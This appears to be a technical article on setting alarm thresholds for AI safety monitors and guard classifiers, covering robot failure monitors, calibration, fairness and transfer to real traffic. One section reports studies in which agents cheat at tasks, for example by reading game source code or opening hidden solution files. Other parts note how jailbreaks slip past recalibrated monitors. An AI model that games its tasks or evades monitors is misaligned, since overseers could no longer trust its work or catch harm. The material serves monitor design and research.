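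If harmless scores have the same average and spread at every step, the band is a constant threshold. It can therefore help only when those scores change in a regular way over a session, and the operator has to use some of the data to estimate one curve for the average and another for the spread.

Setting the threshold at each step to a separate quantile of the harmless scores controls the false alarm rate only per step, so false alarms still add up over the session.

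### A running test of the evidence

Neither method adds up evidence from several mildly suspicious steps, unless the score itself does so. A sequential test such as the anytime e-valuator does. Its likelihood ratio M starts at 1, and each new score updates it:

new M = old M × p(this score, if the session is harmful) / p(this score, if it is harmless)

Both probabilities take the earlier scores into account. With a 5% limit, the alarm comes when M reaches 20.

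If the probabilities are exact, the operator can check M at any moment. In a harmless session, the expected value of M after the next step equals its current value, so the average of M over harmless sessions is at most 1 even if the monitor stops as soon as M reaches 20. If a share q of harmless sessions reach 20, those sessions contribute at least 20 × q to that average, so q can't exceed 5%.

Suppose the monitor only records whether each step looks suspicious, and 5% of steps do in harmless sessions and 30% in harmful ones. A suspicious step multiplies M by 6, and a quiet one multiplies it by about 0.74. Two suspicious steps at the start bring M to 36, which is above the threshold of 20 and sets off an alarm. But after ten quiet steps M is about 0.05, and it takes four suspicious steps in a row to reach the threshold.

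If a session turns harmful late, its harmless beginning therefore delays the alarm. A better model of harmful sessions could allow for late turns. Resetting M to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would also remove the delay, but each reset creates a new chance of a false alarm, so the 5% limit would no longer hold for the whole session.

### What robot monitors show

Researchers have compared constant and moving thresholds most directly on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A session here is one run of the robot, and it counts as harmless if the robot completes its task and harmful if it fails.

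*SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor that reads a robot model's internal activations and is trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures. One test kept three of the ten long simulated tasks in LIBERO-10 out of training. Across four simulated settings, the monitor's two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on new runs of familiar tasks, and 0.78 and 0.77 on unseen tasks, where the best competing method reached 0.74. These figures use the highest score in each run, so they measure how well constant thresholds could separate failures from successes.

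For actual alarms, though, *SAFE* used a threshold band that changes during the run. One of *SAFE*'s two versions adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score climbs even when the robot is doing well. A constant threshold high enough for the end of a long successful run would be too high near the start. The paper doesn't compare constant and changing thresholds.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does compare them on the same scores. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. OpenVLA and π0 are robot models, both tested on LIBERO-10. The two calibrated columns average results for false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

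| Robot model and tasks | Threshold of 0.5, no calibration | Calibrated constant | Moving band |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seen | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLA, unseen | 79.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| π0, seen | 82.7% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| π0, unseen | 70.7% | 70.3% | 89.2% |

The band made no real difference for OpenVLA but a large one for π0. The paper also reports accuracy weighted by how common successes and failures were, so missed failures and false alarms can be estimated separately. Assuming that 84% of the test runs succeeded, which was π0's overall success rate, the calibrated constant detected roughly 54% of failures on seen tasks and 43% on unseen ones, while the band detected about 82% and 85%. Both had false-alarm rates below 10%, so the constant's main problem was missed failures. This is surprising because the training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest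 score in a successful one, which is what a constant threshold needs. The results come from only three random seeds.

The band's alarms also came early enough to be useful, on average 2% to 8% of the run's length before the failure began. GPT-5.2 judged from video when each failure began, and the average covers only failures the monitor detected.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, found the opposite. They used a Gemini model to mark when each failure began and trained a probe on the steps before that point. An alarm at or before that point counted as an early detection. They applied constant and moving thresholds to the probe's scores in 14 experiments, which drew on 218 simulated tasks and held out different tasks or skills.

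| False-alarm target | Threshold | False alarms, seen | Early detection, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Constant | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 10% | Moving band | 9.8% | 33.9% | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| 20% | Constant | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| 20% | Moving band | 18.0% | 54.4% | 30.7% | 47.0% |

On seen tasks, the constant threshold caught almost 20 percentage points more of the failures in time than the band did, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. On unseen tasks, both rules produced more false alarms than their targets allowed, but the constant threshold was still better. With a 15% target, it had a 25.8% false-alarm rate and detected 50.7% of failures early, both better than the band's results with a 20% target.

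The two studies used different scores. They also measured success differently, since Hide-and-Seek also counts alarms that come after the failure has begun. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 66 to 90 successful calibration runs per experiment, which is few for estimating two curves. Their probe's scores may also vary less over a successful run, which would leave the band little to correct. Neither study tests these explanations.

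This result complicates the paper's main comparison between monitors, in which Podolinsky and colleagues paired their own probe with a constant threshold and the *SAFE* monitor with a moving band. On unseen skills, their probe detected 39.0% of failures early, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%, compared with 30.1% for the recurrent version of SAFE. Some of that advantage may come from the threshold rule rather than the probe.

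Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter way to choose a constant threshold. They used exact binomial tests to check 181 candidates against both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate, and set no threshold if none passed. For false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the thresholds that passed stayed within the target on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of experiments, compared with 0% to 29% for the ordinary constant and the band.

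Much of this improvement comes from setting a higher threshold. With a 20% target, the stricter method had 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detection on unseen tasks, almost the same as the ordinary constant with a 10% target (15.6% and 35.3%). At the 20% target, the stricter method set a threshold in only 7 of the 14 experiments. Its clearest advantage is that it sets no threshold when the data can't support both requirements.

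### Step 10 is not the same stage in every session

A band relies on the same step number corresponding to roughly the same stage of the task in different sessions. But one robot may be reaching for a cup at step 10 while another is already putting it down. The average curve then mixes the two stages, and the spread grows to cover both.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to measure time. Absolute time uses the raw step number. Normalised time uses the fraction of the run completed, so the midpoints of a short run and a long run count as the same time. Staged time divides the run into ten equal stages, each with its own threshold. The paper tests each measure with both a band and separate quantiles, and the table gives four of the six combinations. The time of alarm is a percentage of the run's length, and a missed failure counts as 100%.

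| Threshold | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Time of alarm, OpenVLA | Time of alarm, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band, normalised time | 74.4% | 83.8% | 45% | 47% |
| Band, absolute time | 64.5% | 82.5% | 69% | 53% |
| Separate quantiles, normalised time | 61.8% | 79.0% | 15% | 32% |
| Separate quantiles, staged time | 63.8% | 78.2% | 78% | 49% |

Normalised time helped a lot for OpenVLA and only slightly for π0. Separate quantiles with normalised time gave much earlier alarms but lower accuracy, which is consistent with false alarms accumulating. Liu and colleagues didn't include a constant threshold, so their results show which moving threshold worked best but not whether any of them improved on a constant one.

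Normalised time depends on a session's total length, which nobody knows while it is still running. Liu and colleagues use the average length of successful calibration runs instead. If that average is 200 steps, the monitor treats step 100 as the halfway point, even in a run that will take 400. After step 200, it keeps using the final threshold.

Absolute time avoids this guess, but few successful runs reach the late steps, so the curves there consist largely of repeated final scores from runs that have already ended. In simulated robot tasks, the length of a run can also be evidence of failure. The failed LIBERO-10 runs that Liu and colleagues examined all lasted 535 frames, whereas a robot that succeeds can finish sooner. A score that grows with time can therefore separate failures from successes partly by duration. A long conversation with a chatbot is not a sign of failure in the same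 way, and its pace is less regular than a robot's. An operator could instead tie the threshold to events, such as the number of tool calls since the user's last request, but none of these robot studies tested that approach.

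## One threshold on the estimated probability of harm

Thresholds conditioned on the group, the difficulty or the step are usually set to hold the false-alarm rate steady. An operator could try to hold the miss rate steady instead. The two goals often require opposite adjustments for inputs that are hard to judge.

A monitor that is bad at telling harmful hard cases from harmless ones tends to give both middling scores. Suppose harmful cases in the running example score 3 on average if they are easy and only 2 if they are hard. Thresholds of 2.33 for easy cases and 3.33 for hard ones hold false alarms at 1% in each group, but the monitor then catches 75% of harmful easy cases and only 9% of harmful hard ones. To catch 75% of the harmful hard cases too, the operator has to lower the threshold for hard cases to 1.33, and the monitor then flags 37% of the harmless ones.

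Schirmer and colleagues note that reducing one error increases the other. An operator who equalises one of the two rates is therefore implicitly deciding which error matters more. The operator could instead make that decision explicitly by assigning a weight to each error.

### The cost rule

Let r be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the operator knows about it. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and silence is a mistake with probability r. The alarm has the lower expected cost when

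(1 − r) × (cost of a false alarm) < r × (cost of a miss)

which rearranges to

r > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Charles Elkan. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version of the threshold that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. It covers actions that cost the same whether or not they were needed, such as sending a case to a human reviewer. If a review costs $5 and catching a harmful case is worth $1,000, reviewing is worthwhile when r is above 5/1,000, which is again 0.5%.

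The same threshold applies to easy and hard cases because difficulty has already gone into r. Bayes' rule combines it with the suspicion score:

odds of harm = (odds of harm in the group) × (likelihood ratio of the score)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the score is among the group's harmful cases as among its harmless ones.

In the running example, suppose that 0.05% of messages are harmful, that half of the harmful ones are hard, and that harmful messages score 3 on average if easy and 4 if hard. There is then one harmful message for every 3,200 harmless ones among easy messages, and one for every 800 among hard messages. Among easy messages, a score of 2.77, the fixed threshold from earlier, is about 45 times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones. Among hard messages, it is only 2.2 times as common. An easy message with that score therefore has a 1.4% chance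 of being harmful, and a hard one 0.28%.

Pooling the data would hide this difference. *Simultaneous inference* (2008), a statistics paper on when to combine groups, shows that the pooled probability at a given score is a mixture of the groups' probabilities. Here the mixture is 0.6%, which is wrong for both groups.

A single threshold on r is therefore a threshold on the raw score that depends on difficulty. Raising an alarm when r is above 0.5% means raising one when the raw score is above 2.43 for easy messages or above 2.96 for hard ones. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that if some errors are worse than others, the threshold on r has to vary too. An operator who considers a missed biological-weapons request far worse than a missed phishing email should raise alarms about biology at a lower probability of harm.

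### The best way to spend a false-alarm budget

Most operators have a limit on false alarms rather than a cost for each type of error. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, prefer limits because costs are hard to justify, while a limit on one type of error can come from policy. They note that the two approaches are equivalent if the operator knows all the distributions, since each limit then corresponds to some ratio of costs.

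To see why, suppose the operator can choose which combinations of group and score to flag. Each combination uses up some of the budget, in proportion to its share of harmless cases, and adds detections in proportion to its share of harmful ones. The operator should start with the combination that gains the most detections per false alarm, then take the next best, and continue until the budget runs out. This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of statistical tests. For a score s in group g, the gain is

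(g's share of harmful cases / g's share of harmless cases) × (likelihood ratio of s in g)

This quantity is the same in every group at the best thresholds. If it were higher in one group, the operator could lower that group's threshold, raise another's, and catch more harm with the same number of false alarms.

The first factor equals the odds of harm in the group divided by the overall odds of harm. Ranking cases by this gain therefore ranks them by r, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* notes that any score that ranks cases the same way leads to the same decisions once the thresholds are adjusted. The best thresholds equalise the likelihood ratio times the odds of harm across groups, but the false-alarm rates can differ.

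With harm split evenly between easy and hard cases, neither of the earlier rules meets this condition. At the thresholds that give each group a 1% false-alarm rate, allowing one more false alarm on hard cases adds four times as many detections as allowing one more on easy cases. At the fixed threshold, allowing one more on easy cases adds five times as many as allowing one more on hard cases. The best thresholds are between those set by the two rules, at about 2.47 for easy cases and 3.00 for hard ones. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, both correspond to a threshold on r of 0.56%. An operator who chooses a 1% false-alarm budget in this example is in effect treating a miss as 177 times as bad as a false alarm.

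Alfano and colleagues' monitor has one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance, and many pairs of values produce the same overall false-alarm rate. They fixed the gap between the two thresholds in an initial calibration step and did not compare other ways to set it.

The next table gives overall detection rates with a 1% false-alarm budget. In case A, harmful cases again score three units above harmless cases of the same difficulty. In case B, harmful scores average 3 in both groups. The calculation holds the split of harm between the groups fixed, although attackers may move to whichever group has the more lenient threshold.

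| Case | Share of harmful cases that are hard | Fixed threshold | Equal false-alarm rates | Best pair | Best thresholds, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 2.33 and 3.33 |
| A | 50% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 2.47 and 3.00 |
| A | 80% | 83% | 75% | 83% | 2.71 and 2.79 |
| B | 20% | 59% | 67% | 67% | 2.34 and 3.26 |
| B | 50% | 59% | 56% | 61% | 2.56 and 2.90 |
| B | 80% | 59% | 45% | 60% | 2.90 and 2.72 |

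In case A, the best rule has a simple form. Let k be the odds of harm among hard cases divided by the odds among easy ones. Then

hard threshold − easy threshold = 1 − ln(k)/3

If k is 1, harmful cases are split between easy and hard in the same proportion as the rest of the traffic, the gap is 1, and equal false-alarm rates are exactly right. If k is about 20, 83% of harmful cases are hard, the gap is zero, and the fixed threshold is exactly right. If k is higher than that, hard cases should have a lower threshold than easy ones.

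Equal false-alarm rates are riskier in case B, where harmful hard cases don't score higher than harmful easy ones. Changing from the fixed threshold to equal rates raises detection from 59% to 75% on easy cases but lowers it from 59% to 37% on hard cases. Whether the change is better overall depends on how the harm is divided between easy and hard cases.

The best pair is never much more than two points ahead of the better simple rule, but the two simple rules differ by up to 14 points in the table. In this example, an operator therefore gains most from finding out which simple rule suits the traffic, and fairly little from tuning the thresholds after that.

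A difference in noise alone can also justify separate thresholds. In an example from Fan and colleagues, restated for monitors, two equally large groups have the same average scores, 0 for harmless cases and 4 for harmful ones, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. With false alarms limited to 10%, their formula gives thresholds of about 2.08 for the first group and 2.73 for the noisier one, with a miss rate of about 18.2%. They contradict this by reporting a threshold of 2.56 for both groups as the best choice, with a miss rate of 19.5%. When they also require the groups' miss rates to be within 10 percentage points of each other, the thresholds become 3.20 and 2.53, and the overall miss rate rises to 26.2%.

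Some operators may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, because false alarms waste reviewers' time. If the limit applies to the long-run proportion, the best rule is still a single threshold on the probability of harm. *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* (Heller, 2019) describes this as a known result. It also shows that if the limit instead applies to the expected share of a batch's alarms that are false, the best threshold depends on all the scores in the batch.

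### Whether harder tasks bring more misbehaviour

The value of k is an empirical question, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments on AI agents that cheat at their tasks. In these experiments, difficulty means how hard the task is for the monitored model.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, ran the most direct test. They had agents play text games with access to a simulated file system. They planted ways to cheat in that file system so that software could detect cheating without a human or AI judge. These included a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's source code, which the agent could read.

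Five models played three games at five levels of difficulty:

- In Wordle, the number of guesses fell from six to two.
- In Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks rose from three to seven.
- In the 15-puzzle, the number of random moves that scrambled the board rose from 5 to 50.

For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so any single rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The upward trend across models and games is better evidence than the individual rates. In one Wordle run that allowed only two guesses, a model read the source code, found that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, and decided to exploit this. It also opened a file containing the answer.

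Some detected cheating is not deliberate. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and the software counts that as cheating if the file contains the solution.

Three other papers fit the same pattern, though less directly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 coding tasks, three times each, and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. It measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varies, which picks out tasks at the edge of what the models can do. This measure would count a task that no model could solve as easy, because the reward would vary little. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that an internal signal that the task is going badly rises before a model cheats. The paper interprets the signal as pressure that makes cheating more likely, rather than triggering it at a fixed level. *BAITBENCH* (2026),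 which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found cheating rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% in three families of tasks. Those differences show that the type of task matters, but not that difficulty is the reason.

Difficulty can also reduce cheating if it makes the cheat itself harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower cheating rates on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems for every model it tested, and suggests that cheating was harder to carry out on LeetCode. Roth and colleagues made only the cheat harder, by keeping the game the same and hiding the solution file more deeply, and cheating fell. Two of the five models cheated in every run when the instructions gave the file's location, and in none when the models had to find it.

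Harder tasks therefore don't always have a higher k, so an operator needs to measure k for each type of misbehaviour. An agent's history and instructions are also useful context. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A risk estimate can include history and instructions along with task difficulty, while a rule that only equalises false-alarm rates ignores how the odds of harm vary with them.

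These rates come from tests that researchers designed to elicit misbehaviour from models, so they are much higher than an operator should expect in ordinary use. The ratio between the rates on hard and easy tasks could still carry over, although none of these papers tests that. The rates also provide little information about people who misuse a model, so k for misuse would have to come from labelled traffic.

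### Scores that are not probabilities

*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, warns that the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the cases given an estimate of 2% turn out to be harmful. Scores that only rank cases are not enough for the cost rule, but they are enough for the budget version if the ranking is correct across groups as well as within them.

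The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort a classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases in its bin.

Safety classifiers have often been poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' replies, and most of the classifiers were overconfident. One of them, WildGuard, was very good at classifying prompts designed to get around safeguards, but its calibration error on those prompts was 34.9%.

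More recent results are mixed:

- Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found errors of 12.6% to 36.8% for six general-purpose models acting as moderators, and an average of about 13% for four dedicated safety classifiers.
- *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own classifier. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, ranked cases well but made many more mistakes with over 90% confidence.
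- *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a safety classifier's decision was correct. On new datasets the lowest calibration error was 20.6%, although the predictions still ranked decisions well.
- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a classifier that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a simple correction.

The correction in the last of these is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident model in Hu's tests, the best temperature was 9.0, which lowers a probability of 99.9% to 68%. Across the six general-purpose models, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

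Temperature scaling doesn't change how a classifier ranks cases, so it makes no difference to a monitor that uses the score alone. It matters when the operator combines the score with each group's odds of harm, because an overconfident score has log-odds that are too large, which gives the group's odds too little influence on the result.

Even after this correction, the probabilities may be wrong for real traffic. About half the examples in Hu's test sets are harmful. Suppose a score correctly means a 90% chance of harm on such a set, or odds of 9 to 1. If the scores keep the same likelihood ratios in traffic where only 0.05% of messages are harmful, the same score means a 0.45% chance. An operator who doesn't adjust for this difference will raise far too many alarms.

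Average calibration error is also a poor measure of accuracy near the threshold, where accuracy matters most. Llama-3.1-8B's error was only 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on harmless ones, and nearly all real traffic is harmless. When the threshold on r is around 0.5%, an average error of 1.5 percentage points is three times the threshold. A monitor that assigned every message a 0.05% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated on traffic with that rate of harm, but useless as a monitor. A better check would be to have people label cases with estimates near the threshold and count how many are harmful.

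Some scores are too coarse to recalibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a classifier that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When limited to 1% false alarms, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Temperature scaling can't separate cases with identical scores. The effect was milder for a language model that Alfano and colleagues used as a classifier. It gave whole-number scores, and at a setting meant to allow 1% false alarms, it flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless cases (0.6%), partly because of tied scores.

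The evidence on calibration is a strong objection to using a safety classifier's raw output as r, but a weaker one to setting one threshold on the estimated probability of harm, because operators can choose classifiers with finer scores and correct those scores. *UniGuard* (2026) included calibration in its classifier's training. At a confidence threshold chosen on development data, the classifier decided about three quarters of test cases automatically, close to the intended share, while the version trained without calibration decided about two fifths.

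### Estimating harm that is rare

Harm may be too rare for an operator to estimate its probability well. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, an operator would have to label about 200,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones, and then divide those 100 among groups.

An operator can apply the budget version without knowing whether one message in 1,000 or one in 100,000 is harmful. Fan and colleagues prove that their best thresholds don't change when the overall rate of harm changes, provided that the score distributions and each group's share of the harm stay the same. The same is true of the rule here, which uses only each group's share of harmful and harmless cases.

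The share doesn't have to be very accurate either, because k enters the threshold formula through its logarithm. If an operator has 100 harmful examples and half are hard, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40% to 60%. Setting thresholds for 40% or 60% when the true share is 50% lowers overall detection in case A by about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the operator knows the shape of the score distributions. Estimating the likelihood ratio far out in the tail of each group is harder than estimating the share, and poor estimates there could easily reduce detection more than an error in the share would.

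Biased examples are a bigger danger than scarce ones. If most of the known harmful cases are ones the monitor caught, a group with a lenient threshold will appear to contain little harm, which seems to justify the lenient threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where statistical models learn from arrests because nobody observes all crimes. Groups that the police arrest more often for the same behaviour then look riskier than they are. A monitor's operator can reduce the bias by having people review a sample of messages at all score levels. Sampling high-scoring messages more heavily would reduce the number of reviews needed, as long as the operator corrects for the sampling rates.

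### Who bears the false alarms

With the best thresholds for evenly split harm in case A, the monitor flags 0.7% of harmless easy cases and 2.3% of harmless hard ones, so a harmless request is over three times as likely to set off an alarm if it is hard. That is much smaller than the 14-fold difference under the fixed threshold, but some people would still call it unfair, especially if the groups are languages or nationalities.

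*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives two definitions of fairness that would rule out a single threshold. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same false-alarm rate and the same detection rate. Equal opportunity requires only that people who deserve the favourable outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a monitor, the favourable outcome is no alarm and the harmless cases deserve it, so equal opportunity means equal false-alarm rates.

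Their main argument is that a single risk threshold gives the operator little reason to improve a monitor that is worse at judging one group, because the extra false alarms can fall on harmless people in that group. If false-alarm rates are equal across groups, the operator gets extra misses instead. Unlike the users, the operator can collect better data or build a better monitor.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores to measure how much profit a lender would lose under different rules, assuming it breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. The most profitable rule sets each racial group's cutoff at the score where 82% of its borrowers repay, so every group has the same risk threshold. The table shows how much of that profit the lender would keep under the other rules.

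| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One credit-score cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Requiring equalised odds makes the monitor less effective because it holds every group to the accuracy of the group the score predicts worst. In case B, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor can catch 75% of harmful easy cases but only 37% of harmful hard ones. To equalise both rates at that level, the operator would have to deliberately let through about half of the harmful easy cases the monitor could catch.

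Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equalising error rates at all. They argue that a group's false-alarm rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group, as well as on how strictly the decision-maker treats it. Two groups can face the same risk threshold and have different false-alarm rates because one has more people just above the threshold. They call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, whereas they think fairness depends on what happens to people at the threshold.

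Their main example uses data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalising false-positive rates would then require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its account of the consequences makes sense only in this order.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 31% would be detained, while black defendants with the same risk would be released. If most violence happens within communities, black communities would also suffer more violence.

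They also show that making predictions worse can equalise false-positive rates. The risk scores ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with AUROCs of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. One way to equalise the false-positive rates is to blur the scores of black defendants until their AUROC falls to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An operator under pressure to reduce false alarms for one group could do the same to a monitor by discarding the information that separates that group's harmless requests from its harmful ones.

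Comparing how often alarms are correct doesn't solve the problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates can give misleading results about bias. The comparison would also mislead in the running example. At the best thresholds for evenly split harm, about 3.1% of alarms on easy cases and 4.4% of alarms on hard cases are correct, although both groups face the same threshold on r.

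The argument for a single risk threshold is weaker for AI monitors than for courts or banks. Corbett-Davies and Goel's claim that a single threshold serves each community best depends on the losses and benefits staying largely within that community. When a monitor blocks a harmless question about pathogens, the loss falls on biologists, but everyone benefits when it stops a biological attack. The same threshold on r can still minimise total loss without being the best rule for biologists. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that such spillovers, and losses that differ between people, can justify different thresholds for different groups.

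Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument applies more directly, because the company that runs the monitor usually decides how much to spend on improving it. But equal false-alarm rates don't make the company bear all the losses from misses. If the monitor misses a harmful request and a stranger is hurt, the stranger bears most of the loss unless the company is liable.

A cap on each group's false-alarm rate is a possible compromise, and it can leave overall detection only slightly lower. With evenly split harm in case A, an operator could limit the false-alarm rate for hard cases to 1.5% and set the rate for easy cases so that the overall rate stays at 1%. The thresholds would be about 2.38 and 3.17. Overall detection would fall from 77.2% to 76.5%, but harmless people with hard requests would set off about a third fewer alarms.

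## Do thresholds set on one kind of traffic hold on another?

Every rule so far relies on calibration data that resemble the traffic the monitor will face. In the running example, an operator who calibrates only on easy cases gets a threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. On hard cases, the same threshold flags 9.2% of harmless requests. This increase can't be seen in the AUROC, which is 0.983 in both groups if harmful cases score three units above harmless ones of the same difficulty.

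The relative error is also larger when the target is stricter. The same one-unit shift raises the rate from 5% to 26%, from 1% to 9.2%, and from 0.1% to 1.8%, which are roughly five, nine and eighteen times the target. Most of the experiments below use targets of 5% or 10%, so they may understate the problem for deployed systems with limits near 0.1%.

### Rankings transfer better than thresholds

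In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that check whether a described case breaks a written rule. Their data cover 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy and finance. Their own monitor, a simple probe, finds the direction in a model's activations that separates violating cases from compliant ones on average, then scores a new case by its position along that direction.

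They fitted the probe and its threshold in one domain and applied both to another, for all 380 ordered pairs of domains. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and no pair fell below 0.79. The threshold transferred much less reliably. When it flagged 5% of compliant cases in its own domain, the median rate in other domains was 7%, but the 95th percentile was between 26% and 31%.

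Some domains had very few cases, so part of this spread is noise. But with 100 compliant cases for calibration and 100 for testing, chance alone would put the 95th percentile at only about 11%. Average accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%, so the problem was hard to see from that figure.

Converting the scores to probabilities didn't solve the problem either. The average calibration error was 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains, so a single threshold on the estimated probability of harm would also need checking in each domain.

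The ranking can also fail to transfer. When Sadhu and colleagues trained the probe without any compliance data or without any general safety data, then tested it on the kind left out, the AUROC was 0.55 in one direction and 0.48 in the other. Both are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so changing the threshold would not help.

The same team ran existing safety classifiers, at the thresholds their developers had chosen, on three kinds of harmless prompts. The table shows how often each classifier raised a false alarm.

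| Monitor | Ordinary instructions | XSTest safe prompts | Hard OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.1% | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2% | 3.2% | 19.3% |
| The team's probe | 18.2% | 43.7% | 32.7% |

The hard OR-Bench prompts are harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, so few operators would see this mix. Still, anyone who measured WildGuard only on ordinary instructions would conclude that it almost never raises a false alarm.

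On regulatory violations, the shipped thresholds were instead too high, and the safety classifiers typically caught 8% to 22% of violations. Calibrating on ten labelled pairs from the new domain fixed much of this. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.16 to 0.77 with them and to 0.80 with all the available calibration data. However, ten pairs are far too few to guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Even with all the data, a threshold that caught 95% of violations would have flagged about 40% of compliant cases.

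### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied the move from a tidy calibration set to real users, which many operators will face. They tested five monitors on four open models and 12 families of attack. Four of the monitors use a model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and the fifth looks for improbable text.

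Thresholds were set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. They were then tested on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which come from real chatbot users. One monitor, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. On WildChat, false-alarm rates exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and model.

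The small calibration set doesn't explain this. With 200 prompts, a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most of the rates were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

A likelier explanation is that the calibration prompts were too similar to data the detectors already used. MTK's harmless reference prompts and the linear probe's training data also came partly from Dolly. No prompt appeared in both sets, but Dolly prompts as a group scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. An operator who calibrates on a held-out slice of the training data could make the same mistake. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but not perfectly.

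Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on flagging far more harmless users than intended. The losses were also very uneven, as MTK's detection rates after recalibration show:

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
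|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, which adds an optimised suffix | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
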